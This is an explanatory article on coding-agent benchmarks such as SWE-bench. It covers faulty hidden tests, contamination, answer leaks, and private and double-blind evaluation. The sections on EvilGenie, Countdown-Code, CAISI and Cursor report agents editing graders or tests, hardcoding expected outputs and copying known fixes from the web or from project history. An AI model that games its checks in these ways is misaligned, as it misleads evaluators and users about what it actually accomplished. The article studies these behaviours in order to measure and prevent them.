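OpenAI's two audits give the best-known estimates of faulty tests. In the first, from February 2026, OpenAI found material flaws in 59.4% of the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks it examined. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each task, and the flaws were of several kinds:

- In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too narrow, enforcing details of one particular solution.
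- In 18.8%, they were too wide, checking functions that the description never requested.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

One task with wide tests comes from SymPy, a mathematics library. The original change fixed three separate problems in the function `nthroot_mod`, but the description covers only one of them. Models often fixed that one correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

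The 59.4% figure applies only to the audited tasks, which OpenAI chose because they were likely to have problems. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the 500 in the benchmark. The audit cannot show how many of the 362 unaudited tasks are flawed.

OpenAI's July 2026 audit of SWE-bench Pro began with all 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286, which then went through two reviews. In one, agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 broken (27.4% of the public set). In the other, five experienced engineers reviewed each task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI summarises the two results as about 30% and has withdrawn its recommendation to use the benchmark. Neither review covered the tasks that the filter had passed, so any broken tasks it missed would raise the total.

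SWE-Bench Pro V2 repaired or removed 480 of the same 731 tasks, or 66%. The developers repaired and kept 391 of these, so the total does not mean that twice as many tasks were unusable. Some of the repairs only removed details that gave away the solution.

In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) searched for overspecified tests automatically. They asked two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, whether every reasonable correct fix would pass a task's fail-to-pass tests, and counted the task as overspecified only if both models thought some such fix would fail. On tasks with known answers, this method caught 89% of the overspecified ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. The researchers could not measure the false alarm rate on Pro because they had no Pro tasks known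 to be sound.

One flagged task involves a date-selection widget in Django, a web framework. The task is to fix a crash that occurs when someone submits a very large year. The hidden test requires the widget to return exactly "0-0-0" for such a date, but the issue describing the crash doesn't include this value. When a date is invalid for some other reason, the widget gives back the date as submitted. A fix that treated very large years the same way would prevent the crash, but the hidden test would reject it.

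To find out whether such tests had rejected good work, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen them and then regraded 2,186 failed fixes from the top 30 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, of which 61% passed. Loosening any test lets more programs through, so as a comparison they also made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed fixes passed those. The difference supports the judges' assessments, though not every fix that passed was correct, because a relaxed test may accept programs that the original was right to reject. The model that loosened the tests was also one of the two judges.

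### When faulty tests create a gap

If a quarter of the tests in both tiers are unfair, both scores will be too low, but there may be no gap between them. Unfair tests create a gap when the hidden tier has more of them, or when developers can learn from the public ones. A team that reads its failures on public tasks can discover that a Django test requires "0-0-0" and tell its agent. Suppose a fifth of the tasks in each tier depend on such unstated details, and the team learns the details for half of the public ones. Its public score rises by ten points and its hidden score doesn't change. The agent has fitted the public tests, but its failures on the corresponding hidden tasks don't show that it is bad at programming.

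A simple formula shows what faulty tests do to a score. Let *C* be the share of tasks for which the system writes a correct program, *r* the share of correct programs that the tests reject, and *w* the share of wrong programs that they accept. The measured score is

$$H = C(1-r) + (1-C)w.$$

If *C* is 60%, *r* is 10% and *w* is 15%, then *H* is 54% + 6% = 60%. *H* equals *C* here only because the two kinds of error cancel. With the same error rates, a system that writes correct programs for 80% of the tasks would score 75%. The scores rank the two systems correctly, but the difference between them shrinks from 20 points to 15.

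The ranking is reliable only if the tests are equally fair to every system's programs, and they may not be. One agent may guess the expected name or error message more often than another. In Aggarwal and Hu's experiment, counting every newly passing fix as correct would add 33 to 60 tasks to each of the top 30 submissions and move 28 of them by up to ten places in the ranking. Those gains are upper limits, and closely matched submissions change places easily, but the results are still good reason not to read much into small differences on this leaderboard.

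### Hidden tests as a detector of cheating

EvilGenie examined whether hidden tests can detect reward hacking. Gabor and colleagues ran three commercial agents from 2025: Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agents worked in a folder that contained the problem, the visible tests and the program that ran them, and they could edit any of these files. The researchers compared three detectors: the hidden tests, a check for edited test files, and a language model that read the final program. Human reviewers examined the cases that any detector flagged.

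Fourteen programs passed all the visible tests and failed at least one hidden test. If a gap were proof of cheating, all 14 would have been hacks. The reviewers found:

| Finding | Programs |
|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 7 |
| A shortcut that works only for some inputs | 3 |
| A correct method that was too slow | 3 |
| A missed edge case | 1 |

Seven of the 14 alarms were reward hacking, and four came from honest attempts. Five of the seven hacks occurred on nine problems with faulty tests. In one of these problems, any pair of numbers meeting certain conditions is a valid answer, but the grader accepts only (20250126, 1). An agent can hardly pass such a test without copying the expected output, and Gabor and colleagues acknowledge that a user might reasonably consider the copying harmless.

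The hidden tests also missed some cases. Three shortcuts passed every test, and some hardcoded programs failed even the visible ones, so a search for programs with a gap between visible and hidden scores would never find them.

The language models did better. On the problems without faulty tests, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case. It correctly cleared the honest programs that had failed only hidden tests, so the researchers found that adding hidden tests to the judge helped very little. Their comparison may overstate the judges' accuracy, because the human reviewers could not read every unflagged program. The problems were also short contest exercises, and Gabor and colleagues cite another study in which judges did substantially worse on SWE-bench.

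In one unusual setting, a gap proves hacking. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gives models an arithmetic puzzle in which they must combine a set of numbers, using each once, to reach a target. The model can rewrite both the file that contains the puzzle and the file that contains the code for checking the answer. The public result is whether the checking code reports success, and the hidden result is whether the answer solves the original puzzle. The paper defines reward hacking as a public success with a hidden failure.

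This definition works because the hidden check has the same requirements and difficulty as the original visible one. An answer that passes the unmodified check is also correct, so the two results can differ only if the model changed the puzzle or the checking code. One 7-billion-parameter model was first trained on examples of which only about 1.2% contained such tricks, then trained with reinforcement learning on the visible result. It hacked more than 96% of the puzzles after this training.

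For HumanEval and a set of LeetCode problems, the same researchers showed up to three tests per problem and hid the others. They did not count every hidden failure as cheating, because an honest program for an ordinary programming problem can easily pass three tests and fail the fourth. Instead, they had a separate model, GPT-5 nano, read each program together with both groups of tests and check for values copied from the visible tests and functions that simply return a fixed answer.

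### A bad detector can still give a better score

Detecting cheating requires knowing why a program failed, so the missed edge case in EvilGenie is a false alarm for someone looking for cheats. But the program is still wrong, even though it passed the visible tests, and the hidden test correctly excludes it from a performance score, which only counts correct programs.

The results for Claude Code show how much hidden tests help. On the 145 problems without faulty tests, 70 of its programs passed the visible tests (48.3%), and 64 of those also passed the hidden tests (44.1%). After judges and reviewers removed the shortcuts, 61 legitimate solutions were left (42.1%). The visible score was about six points too high and the hidden score about two. Only one of the six programs that the hidden tests removed was a reward hack, so most of the improvement came from removing programs that were not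 hacks. The 42.1% figure is partly based on these tests, so the true figure would be lower if both the tests and the judges missed errors.

The size of the gap is also a poor way to rank systems. *Relic* describes a system for coordinating coding agents and compares several ways of organising them, reporting scores on exposed and held-out cases.

| System | Exposed cases | Held-out cases | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
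| Single agent | 11.97% | 6.86% | 5.1 points |
| Team of eight agents | 22.56% | 8.17% | 14.4 points |
| Structured team | 19.31% | 9.57% | 9.7 points |
| Structured team with learned rules | 25.89% | 17.28% | 8.6 points |

The single agent has the smallest gap but also the lowest scores, and a system that fails every test would have no gap. The team with learned rules scored highest on the held-out cases, although those estimates are very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 4.46% to 45.02% for the highest score. The paper says its held-out cases test "withheld requirements", so part of each gap may come from requirements that the agents never saw.

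### Hidden tests that accept wrong programs

A small gap is reassuring only if the hidden tests could have caught an error. *Veritas* (2026) describes an audit that deliberately damaged correct solutions to test whether graders would detect the damage. In DeepSWE, a benchmark with hand-written checks for each task, the auditors removed one block of changes from the reference solution. The damaged solution still received full marks on 36 of 106 tasks, about a third. Some of the missing blocks may not have mattered to the task, but that probably doesn't explain all 36. In τ²-bench, which tests agents on customer-service tasks, the graders for 33 of the 146 audited tasks passed an agent that did almost the right thing, although they failed one that did nothing.

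Benchmark developers often check a new task by confirming that the reference solution passes and an untouched program fails. *ProbeAgent* (2026), which describes a system for building test tasks, shows how much this check can miss. In 1,451 rounds of task building, 349 candidates failed the check, and a reviewer rejected another 638 that had passed it. In 565 rounds, the reviewer found a shortcut that earned the reward without the intended work. In 323, the grader did not check the requested outcome, and in 255 it imposed an unstated requirement. A round could have more than one of these faults.

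Weak tests can inflate scores substantially. Aggarwal and Hu cite SWE-ABS, a project that added tests to SWE-bench Verified by writing plausible wrong fixes and then tests to reject them. The new tests rejected about 20% of the fixes that the original tests had accepted from the top 30 submissions, and all 30 changed rank. Together with the results from the relaxed tests, this suggests that the benchmark rejects many correct programs and accepts many wrong ones.

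Having an agent write more hidden tests can make a benchmark better or worse. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), four coding agents wrote checks from specifications for 291 tasks. The agents missed a violation on 18 to 35% of the tasks and rejected a valid program on 15 to 27%. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of catching violations was eight percentage points higher than GLM-5.3's, but so was its rate of false alarms. An evaluator who counted only the violations caught would have preferred GPT-5.6 Sol without accounting for those extra false alarms.

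Even perfect tests of a program's behaviour may not show whether a project would accept the code. *SWE-Gate* (2026) gives agents a bug to fix along with constraints of the kind that matter in code review, and checks the two with separate tests. Four models produced 644 fixes that passed the functional tests, but 221 of them (34.3%) violated the review constraints, which the agents had been told about. A benchmark with only the functional tests would have counted all 644 as successes, even if it had kept those tests secret.

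## How hidden tests leak, and what secrecy costs

Even a fair and thorough hidden test stops working once its answer reaches the system being evaluated. The model may have trained on the solution, or an agent may find it online during the task. The company that runs the model may log the test questions, and every score gives developers a little information about the tests. Benchmark maintainers can prevent most of these leaks, but withholding more makes their work harder for others to check.

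### Solutions in the training data

Contamination is a model's exposure to a benchmark's tasks, tests or solutions before the evaluation. It is hard to avoid with SWE-bench because the fixes come from popular open-source projects that many AI developers use as training data. OpenAI first noticed it in its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description doesn't explicitly request. GPT-5.2's written reasoning named the parameter and dated its introduction to around Django 4.1.

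For its February 2026 report, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 was given the task's ID, description, original fix and tests, and had up to 15 turns to draw details out of the other model, changing its approach after each answer. A judge model rated how much new information about the task each answer contained, and in the strongest cases a second judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Given only the ID of one Django task, Gemini 3 Flash produced the corrected pattern for valid usernames. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment from another project verbatim.

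These examples prove exposure, but they don't show how many tasks each model remembers or how much this adds to its score. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) investigated both questions. Experts revealed each issue description to a model one piece at a time, without the repository, and looked for correct details missing from the prompt. For every model, more than 65% of the tasks showed clear signs of leakage, and on more than 18% the model recalled part of the fix or its tests. The 65% figure seems to include cases where the model only named the right file or function, which a programmer who knows Django well could sometimes guess.

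To measure the effect on scores, the researchers disguised the repositories. They reworded the issues, renamed the projects' own files, classes and functions (`QuerySet` might become `LedgerSuite`), reordered definitions, and rewrote code near the bug without changing its behaviour. Four models' scores on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points.

Disguised code might be harder to work with, so the researchers applied the same disguise to tasks from SWE-rebench that were newer than all four models. The agents took more steps on these tasks, but their scores stayed about the same. This is good evidence that the drop on SWE-bench Verified came from lost familiarity. That familiarity could be memory of particular fixes or general knowledge of famous projects, which users may well want in a coding assistant. Comparing the two sets of tasks can distinguish between these explanations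 only if the newer tasks come from equally well-known projects.

Contamination can also distort comparisons, because models differ in how much they reproduce. *E2E-SWE* has agents build whole programs whose reference versions are public on GitHub. It checked every run of 12 consecutive tokens (small units of code) in each agent's program and measured what share also occurred in the reference code. Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 each exceeded 50% on 24 to 30 tasks, and the highest overlap was 98%. Eight other models never exceeded 50%.

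Not every check finds copying. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that includes refactoring and test writing, compared agents' successful changes with the original ones and found too little overlap for verbatim recall, though a model could still have remembered the idea of a fix and written it differently. *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025) cites several papers for the older argument that contamination matters little on SWE-bench. One is the original SWE-bench paper, which found that a task's difficulty did not depend on its date. That result concerned much older models, and it is weak reassurance about current ones now that researchers have extracted fixes directly.

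Anthropic still reports SWE-bench scores but, according to *SWE Atlas*, screens the tasks for signs of memorisation and excludes those it flags. This is better than ignoring the problem, but the company that benefits from the score also decides which tasks to exclude, and its screen can catch only memorisation that shows the signs it checks for.

### Answers within the agent's reach

An agent can also find an answer it never saw in training. Sometimes the answer is in the task itself. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Aleithan and others in which 32.67% of successful fixes involved solutions already in the issue text or comments. In other cases, the agent finds the fix in the project's later history or on the web.

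CAISI, the AI centre of the US standards institute NIST, searched its evaluation logs for such look-ups and reported the results in November 2025. It had given agents internet access on SWE-bench Verified so that they could install the software each task needed. In two of 498 tasks, OpenAI's o3 used this access to read a newer version of the project in which the bug was already fixed. CAISI found no successful look-ups by the four other models, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, although its search may have missed some. Opus 4 sometimes viewed later changes in a project's history, but never the fix for the issue it was working on.

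CAISI distinguishes this from contaminated training data because it can happen even on tasks newer than the model.

Look-ups were far more common in a later study from Cursor, which sells a coding agent. In Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, a language model audited 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro. In 57% of the attempts, Opus found the accepted change or the corrected file on the web and copied it almost exactly. In 9%, it extracted the fix from the project's history, which the task environment included. The auditor classed 63% of the successful attempts as ones in which Opus had retrieved the fix.

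Cursor then repeated the evaluation in a sealed environment. Before the agent started, the harness replaced the project's history with a single snapshot and blocked all network traffic except downloads from approved package sites. The company did the same for SWE-bench Multilingual, a similar benchmark that covers several programming languages.

| Benchmark | Model | Ordinary harness | Sealed harness | Drop in points |
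|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Composer 2.5 (Cursor) | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.8 Max | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 (Cursor) | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Claude Opus 4.6 Max | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |

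Opus 4.6 also lost less than a point on SWE-bench Pro. On SWE-bench Multilingual, Composer 2.5 fell from ninth to last among the 18 model settings Cursor compared, so the open environment had changed the ranking as well as the scores.

The number of look-ups is a poor measure of how much they inflated the score. Opus 4.8 Max solved about 637 of the 731 Pro tasks and retrieved the fix for 63% of those, or about 400. With the environment sealed, it solved only about 103 fewer tasks. Opus could apparently solve most of the looked-up tasks without look-ups, though it may have remembered some answers from training, which sealing does not prevent.

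Cursor has a commercial interest in this result. Its own benchmark, CursorBench, uses tasks from non-public code, and Jain recommends such benchmarks over those that use historical public projects. But Cursor's own model had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro, which the company had no obvious reason to invent. The sizes of the drops are less certain than their direction. Cursor used old copies of the task environments, from before SWE-bench's maintainers removed later history from theirs. Look-up attempts also became more common when the prompt told the model to keep working without stopping. A sealed agent loses access to legitimate documentation as well as the answers, which could account for part of the difference.

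According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, removed SWE-bench Pro from its coding index in mid-June 2026 because some models were copying fixes from project histories. After the firm replaced it with DeepSWE, Codex with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Code with Opus 4.8. The two benchmarks also differ in other ways, so copying may not explain the whole change.

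Agents have also sometimes interfered with grading itself, which evaluators have to prevent by securing the harness rather than by hiding tests.

### Logged prompts and repeated scores

Tasks that are absent from the web can still leak if a closed model's provider logs the prompts. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) note in *Double Blind Evals* that such evaluations have long relied on contracts and promises not to log prompts, but that the material could still enter later training by accident. Scale AI is stricter with SEAL, its set of private leaderboards. According to Truong and colleagues, the company may refuse to rank a model whose developer could have seen the prompts through earlier requests.

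Repeated scores release information more slowly, but even an occasional look makes a holdout less independent. *IBIB* (2026), a private benchmark for business AI systems, requires operators to acknowledge this by including the phrase "consume-private-reserve" in the configuration before they run the reserved tasks. Its developers, who work for the AI vendor Iterate.ai, disclose that they have now used the reserve.

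Secrecy also can't stop a developer from testing many versions of a model and announcing only the best. Truong and colleagues cite reports that Meta tried 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, where users compare anonymous models on their own prompts, and published only the strongest.

### SWE-bench-secret

If contamination inflates public scores, the same agents should do worse on comparable private tasks. Kio (2024) tried to test this in *SWE-bench-secret*, a University of Waterloo master's thesis, with 457 tasks from three popular GitHub projects. Kio kept the choice of projects and tasks secret. Researchers submit an agent, Kio's system runs it, and they receive the results and logs with identifying details removed.

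Because of time and cost, the thesis reports results for only 58 of the 457 tasks. Two agents attempted them, both running GPT-4o.

| Agent | Public tasks | Private tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 18.33% | 1.72% (1 of 58) |
| AutoCodeRover | 19.00% | 3.45% (2 of 58) |

The drop is too large to be luck, since an agent with a true solve rate of 19% would solve two or fewer of 58 independent tasks less than once in a thousand trials. But the thesis does not establish that the private tasks were as hard as the public ones, so contamination, harder tasks, or both could explain the drop.

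The dates of the solved tasks count against a simple contamination explanation. The three projects are public, so GPT-4o may have trained on their fixes from 2022 and 2023, but probably not on those from 2024. If it succeeded by remembering fixes, it should have done better on the older tasks, but both agents solved only tasks from 2024 and failed all 29 older ones. With so few successes, this pattern could easily be chance. It could also reflect the choice of projects, since 27 of the 29 tasks from 2024 came from one project, which supplied none of the older tasks.

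Another possibility is tuning. Both agents were already on a public SWE-bench leaderboard, and their developers may have adapted them to its tasks without GPT-4o having memorised anything. The thesis shows that these agents' public scores poorly predicted their performance on three other projects, but it can't establish the cause.

Its secrecy was also partial. The fixes remained public on GitHub, and Kio acknowledges that researchers might work out which projects the tasks came from. AutoCodeRover also used GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure service, so the task text left the protected environment.

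### What each remedy protects

| Remedy | What it guards against | What it leaves open | Whom one must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh tasks | Training on the solutions | Look-ups, once the fix is online | Model developers, about when their training data ends |
| Private repositories | Training and look-ups | Logging by the model's provider | The keeper, the code's owners and the provider |
| Limits on submissions | Gradual fitting through scores | Training, look-ups and logging | The keeper, to count attempts; contestants, not to use several accounts |
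| Retirement | Further claims based on a leaked test | The need for a replacement | Whoever decides when to retire it |
| Sealed exam, published later | Tuning to the tasks and unannounced changes to them | Overlap with training data; hidden changes to closed models | The organisers, and providers of closed models |
| Double-blind evaluation | Logging of prompts and exposure of the model | Faulty tests and earlier leaks | The chip makers and the software in the enclave |

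Fresh tasks are the simplest remedy, but Chen, Yang and colleagues point out that collections of recent issues are small and cover few kinds of problem. New tasks must also be as difficult as the old ones for the scores to be comparable. GSM1k achieved this with new school mathematics problems written to mirror those in an older benchmark, GSM8k. Some models' accuracy was up to 13% lower on the new problems, and *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) cites GSM1k as evidence of contamination.

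Benchmark creators who publish their tasks can make accidental training less likely. OpenAI recommends password protection and canary strings, unique markers that let model developers find benchmark files and remove them from training data. Both safeguards depend on model developers and everyone who copies the files to respect them.

Retiring a benchmark works only if people agree that it should be retired. By the time OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Pro, the best score on its public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Each change of benchmark also means that new scores can't be compared directly with earlier ones.

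#### The sealed exam

Cruz and Aji propose an event modelled on the International Mathematical Olympiad, in which secrecy is temporary. Organisers collect difficult tasks through an open call and publish the rules, budgets and scoring policies, but keep the tasks and their types secret. They put the tasks in an encrypted archive and publish its hash, which would change if anyone altered the archive. Developers then commit to a fixed version of their model before the organisers run every entry through the same harness. After scoring, the organisers publish the tasks and the code.

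Each team submits one version before seeing any task, so it can't try 27 versions on the exam and report the best. It can still use other benchmarks to choose a version beforehand, but a lucky score there won't raise its exam score. The provider of a closed model can log the tasks during the exam, but this does little harm to that round because the entries are already fixed and the tasks will soon be public.

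The hash proves that the organisers didn't change the tasks, but not that nobody leaked them. To prevent leaks, Cruz and Aji rely on restricted access and conflict-of-interest rules, and they suggest barring task authors from entering models. They also recommend reporting closed models separately, because a provider could change its model during the event or route requests to undisclosed tools. The proposal has not been piloted, and a small set of tasks may favour some models by chance.

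#### The double-blind pilot

Google DeepMind's August 2026 pilot deals with logging. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) explain in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that an outside evaluation of a closed model used to put one side at risk, because either the evaluator had to hand over its prompts or the developer had to hand over the model's weights (the numbers that define it).

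The pilot placed both in a secure enclave, a computing environment whose chips encrypt everything in memory. Trask and colleagues describe how the two sides can rely on it without trusting each other. When the enclave starts, the chip signs a hash of the software it is running. Each side checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the software it expects. Once these checks pass, the developer uploads its weights and the evaluator uploads its prompts over encrypted connections. After the run, the evaluator receives the aggregate results and the enclave shuts down. If either side wants to hide part of its own code, the enclave restricts that part to approved functions that cannot send data out.

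AVERI, an institute for AI verification, used this arrangement to test Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unreleased prompts from the MLCommons safety benchmark AILuminate. Singapore's AI Safety Institute tested the same model on its own private prompts. OpenMined, the nonprofit that built the PySyft software, reports in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses. In an earlier trial in 2024, Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute used only public material, including the old model GPT-2.

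The guarantee fails if the software has a security hole, if the chip's secret keys leak, or if the chip maker and the cloud provider work together against a user. In this pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the model's owner, so the evaluators depended heavily on their own checks of the software and on the chip makers.

The pilot did not involve coding agents, whose evaluations would be harder to secure. An agent needs a repository, tools and often software downloads, and tests could leak through any connection out of the enclave.

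### The argument over open and private benchmarks

The strongest case against secrecy comes from the faults people have found in public tests. OpenAI could review SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks only because it could read them. The Decoder describes one task in which the instructions ask for a single space but the hidden test expects two, so an agent that follows the instructions fails. If a private task had the same fault, outsiders would see a lower score but couldn't find out why. Under double-blind evaluation, even the model's developer cannot examine the failures.

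Outsiders also have to trust whoever holds the hidden tests to report scores accurately. The *IBIB* paper calls its own private collection "unfalsifiable by the reader". *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) complains more broadly that private benchmarks give their curators sole control over access, updates and scoring.

Some curators have financial reasons to misuse that control. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, examine companies such as Scale AI, which sell training data to the developers whose models they rank. Such a company could design an evaluation around its clients' strengths. It could also favour them unintentionally, if its training data and test questions follow similar patterns. Bansal and Maini raise the possibility of disclosure rules and internal barriers like those that financial firms must keep between divisions. They do not show that Scale AI has altered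 a ranking.

As a compromise, Truong and colleagues propose keeping a benchmark's content (its questions, answers and scoring rules) private while publishing its design, which is the account of what the benchmark measures and the evidence that it does so. Their main precedent is the SAT, the American college admissions test. The College Board keeps current questions confidential but publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades.

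For the private half, Truong and colleagues draw on economic models of people who adapt to how others judge them. In one, workers who don't know which measures will determine their reward spread their effort across all of them. A developer who doesn't know the test questions likewise has more reason to improve the AI model generally. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends on the economic model's assumptions, and that openness can be better when adapting to the test produces real improvement.

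They also describe two opposing positions. Advocates of full openness argue that any hidden part reduces oversight and favours those with privileged access, and that benchmark authors should counter contamination by continually adding tasks. Advocates of full secrecy reply that models can memorise almost anything public, so an honest measurement matters more than one that others can reproduce. Truong and colleagues answer that separating a benchmark's content from its design can preserve much of the benefit of both openness and secrecy.

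The compromise leaves a serious gap for coding benchmarks. The faults in SWE-bench Pro were in particular sentences and tests, so no description of the design would have revealed them. Independent auditors with confidential access could find some of them, but they would be one more party to trust. Cruz and Aji would instead let everyone see the content after scoring, which permits a full audit but requires new hidden tasks each time. Benchmarks that use commercial code may not have that option, since the companies that supplied the code would have to agree to its publication.

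## Screening first and confirming later

Every use of a hidden tier risks a leak and makes the tier slightly less independent, and a replacement is expensive to build. Teams can use the hidden tier less often by working in two stages. They first try all their ideas on the public tier, where a mistake does little harm, and then test only the promising ones on the hidden tier, once each.

### The procedure

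Suppose a team suspects that its coding agent would solve more tasks if the prompt told it to write its own tests before changing any code. The team would proceed as follows:

1. Write down the hypothesis, with the baseline, the measure of success and the smallest gain worth having. Here the baseline is the same agent without the instruction, and the measure is the share of tasks solved.
2. Fix the threshold for each stage, the number of attempts per task, any tasks to exclude, and the stopping rule, which is the condition that ends the experiment.
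3. Run both versions on the public tier. If the gain misses the threshold, stop and leave the hidden tier closed.
4. If the gain meets the threshold, freeze both versions and let them generate fresh outputs for the confirmation.
5. Score those outputs on the hidden tier once, and report the result whatever it is.

The team can't reuse the outputs from the screen in step 4. They picked this idea because those outputs did well, so selection bias may have inflated the score.

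Preregistration means recording the first two steps, with a date, before the data exist. It stops a team from moving a threshold, dropping awkward tasks or changing the baseline after seeing the results. A record on an outside registry is more convincing than one in the team's own files, because the team can't quietly alter it. The team also has to do what it registered. Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, registered the last of their four studies on a public registry but failed to commit the hashes of their prompts before the first replication run, so they presented all of that study's results as descriptive.

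A stopping rule matters because every extra look at the data is another chance of a false positive. Suppose an idea has no effect, and the team runs a two-sided test at the 5% level after each of five equal batches of tasks, stopping at the first significant result. The chance of a false positive is then about 14%. Retrying a failed idea on a second hidden set also raises the chance, from 5% to 9.75% if the two tests are independent. İşcan allows each idea only one confirmation test, with no retry after a failure.

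The number of attempts belongs in the plan because extra attempts alone can raise a score. In a replay of stored programs, İşcan found that an adaptive method for choosing sampling settings beat the best fixed setting by six percentage points (p = 0.014). But the adaptive method had drawn 12 programs per task, and the fixed settings only eight. When both drew eight, the lead fell to 2.2 points (p = 0.20), and İşcan withdrew the claim.

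### What has to be fresh

A confirmation can use new test cases, new outputs or new tasks, and the choice determines what the team can conclude.

| New material | What happens | What a second success shows | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test cases | The same program runs on more inputs | The program does more than fit the tests that guided its development | Whether the system would write a correct program again |
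| Outputs | The system attempts the same tasks again | The first success did not depend on lucky outputs | Whether the gain carries over to other tasks |
| Tasks | The system attempts tasks that nobody used in development | The gain extends to other tasks of the same kind | Whether it extends to different kinds of task |

New tasks support the broadest claim, but they are the most expensive to produce. Fresh outputs on the public tasks require only computing time, so they are a useful second screen against lucky runs.

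### Twenty ideas

Suppose the team has 20 ideas, of which two improve the agent and 18 do nothing. The screen passes 80% of real improvements (its power) and 10% of useless ideas (its false-positive rate). The confirmation on the hidden tier has the same power but a stricter false-positive rate of 5%. The table shows how many ideas remain on average.

| Stage | Real ideas | Useless ideas | Total | Share real |
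|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2 | 18 | 20 | 10% |
| After the screen | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | 18 × 0.1 = 1.8 | 3.4 | 47% |
| After the confirmation | 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28 | 1.8 × 0.05 = 0.09 | 1.37 | 93% |

An idea that has passed only the screen is therefore slightly more likely to be useless than real, even though the screen is fairly good. Useless ideas are so common at the start that the tenth of them that pass the screen outnumber the real ones.

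The team consults the hidden tier about three times instead of 20. Without the screen, it would test all 20 ideas on the hidden tier and confirm an average of 1.6 real ideas and 0.9 useless ones, so only 64% of confirmed ideas would be real. The chance of confirming at least one useless idea would be 60%, compared with about 9% for the two-stage design.

The drawback is that the team misses some real improvements. Of the two real improvements, an average of 0.4 fail the screen and another 0.32 fail the confirmation, so the team finds 1.28 instead of the 1.6 it would have found by testing everything on the hidden tier. There is a 13% chance that it misses both.

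A more lenient screen loses fewer real ideas. With 95% power and a false-positive rate of 30%, it would lose only 0.1 on average, and 1.52 would survive both stages. But 7.3 ideas would go to the hidden tier, and the share of confirmed ideas that are real would fall to 85%. If public tasks are plentiful, the team can instead run the screen on more of them, which raises its power without raising the false-positive rate.

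These figures hold only if useless ideas pass the public tier by luck alone, which isn't the case when an agent can exploit the public tests. In the worst case, all 18 useless ideas pass the screen as exploits, and an average of 19.6 ideas go to the hidden tier, so the screen saves almost no hidden-tier testing. If the exploits don't work there, about 59% of the confirmed ideas are real. The figures also depend on errors in the two stages being independent, which they aren't if both tiers share a fault.

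### A screen that kept the hidden tier closed

*Form, Not Content?*, a July 2026 preprint by İşcan, used a public screen to decide whether to open the hidden tier. It tested whether a small model repairs its programs better when it receives information learned from earlier errors. The model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, fits on a laptop's graphics card. İşcan gave it 40 tasks from HumanEval+ and MBPP+, two collections of short Python exercises, and chose tasks on which the model had a record of failing the public tests.

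Each arm, meaning each version of the treatment or a control, generated four programs per unit. İşcan counted a unit as unlocked if at least one of the four passed all the public tests. In the prompt study, the error information went into the model's prompt. There were four arms and 640 programs:

- The treatment was a repair prompt from a controller that had learned from past errors and kept learning during the run.
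- The content-free placebo kept the same task and layout but replaced the error information with text that had no relevant content.
- The mismatched placebo contained plausible error information from a different unit.
- The baseline used the controller in its initial state, without further learning.

In the training study, İşcan put the error information into an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained while the model stayed unchanged. He trained the treatment adapter on 1,964 examples, each pairing a task and a failed program with the program's errors. He trained the placebo adapter on the same examples with the errors shuffled between tasks, and the baseline had no adapter. The three arms produced 480 programs.

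İşcan set the passing rule before the run. The treatment had to beat every other arm in its study by a fixed net lead, which is the number of units only the treatment unlocked minus the number only the other arm unlocked.

| Study | Treatment compared with | Only treatment unlocked | Only other arm unlocked | Net lead | Required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Content-free placebo | 2 | 4 | −2 | 5 |
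| Prompt | Mismatched placebo | 4 | 2 | +2 | 5 |
| Prompt | Baseline | 5 | 2 | +3 | 3 |
| Training | Shuffled-error placebo | 1 | 3 | −2 | 4 |
| Training | Baseline | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

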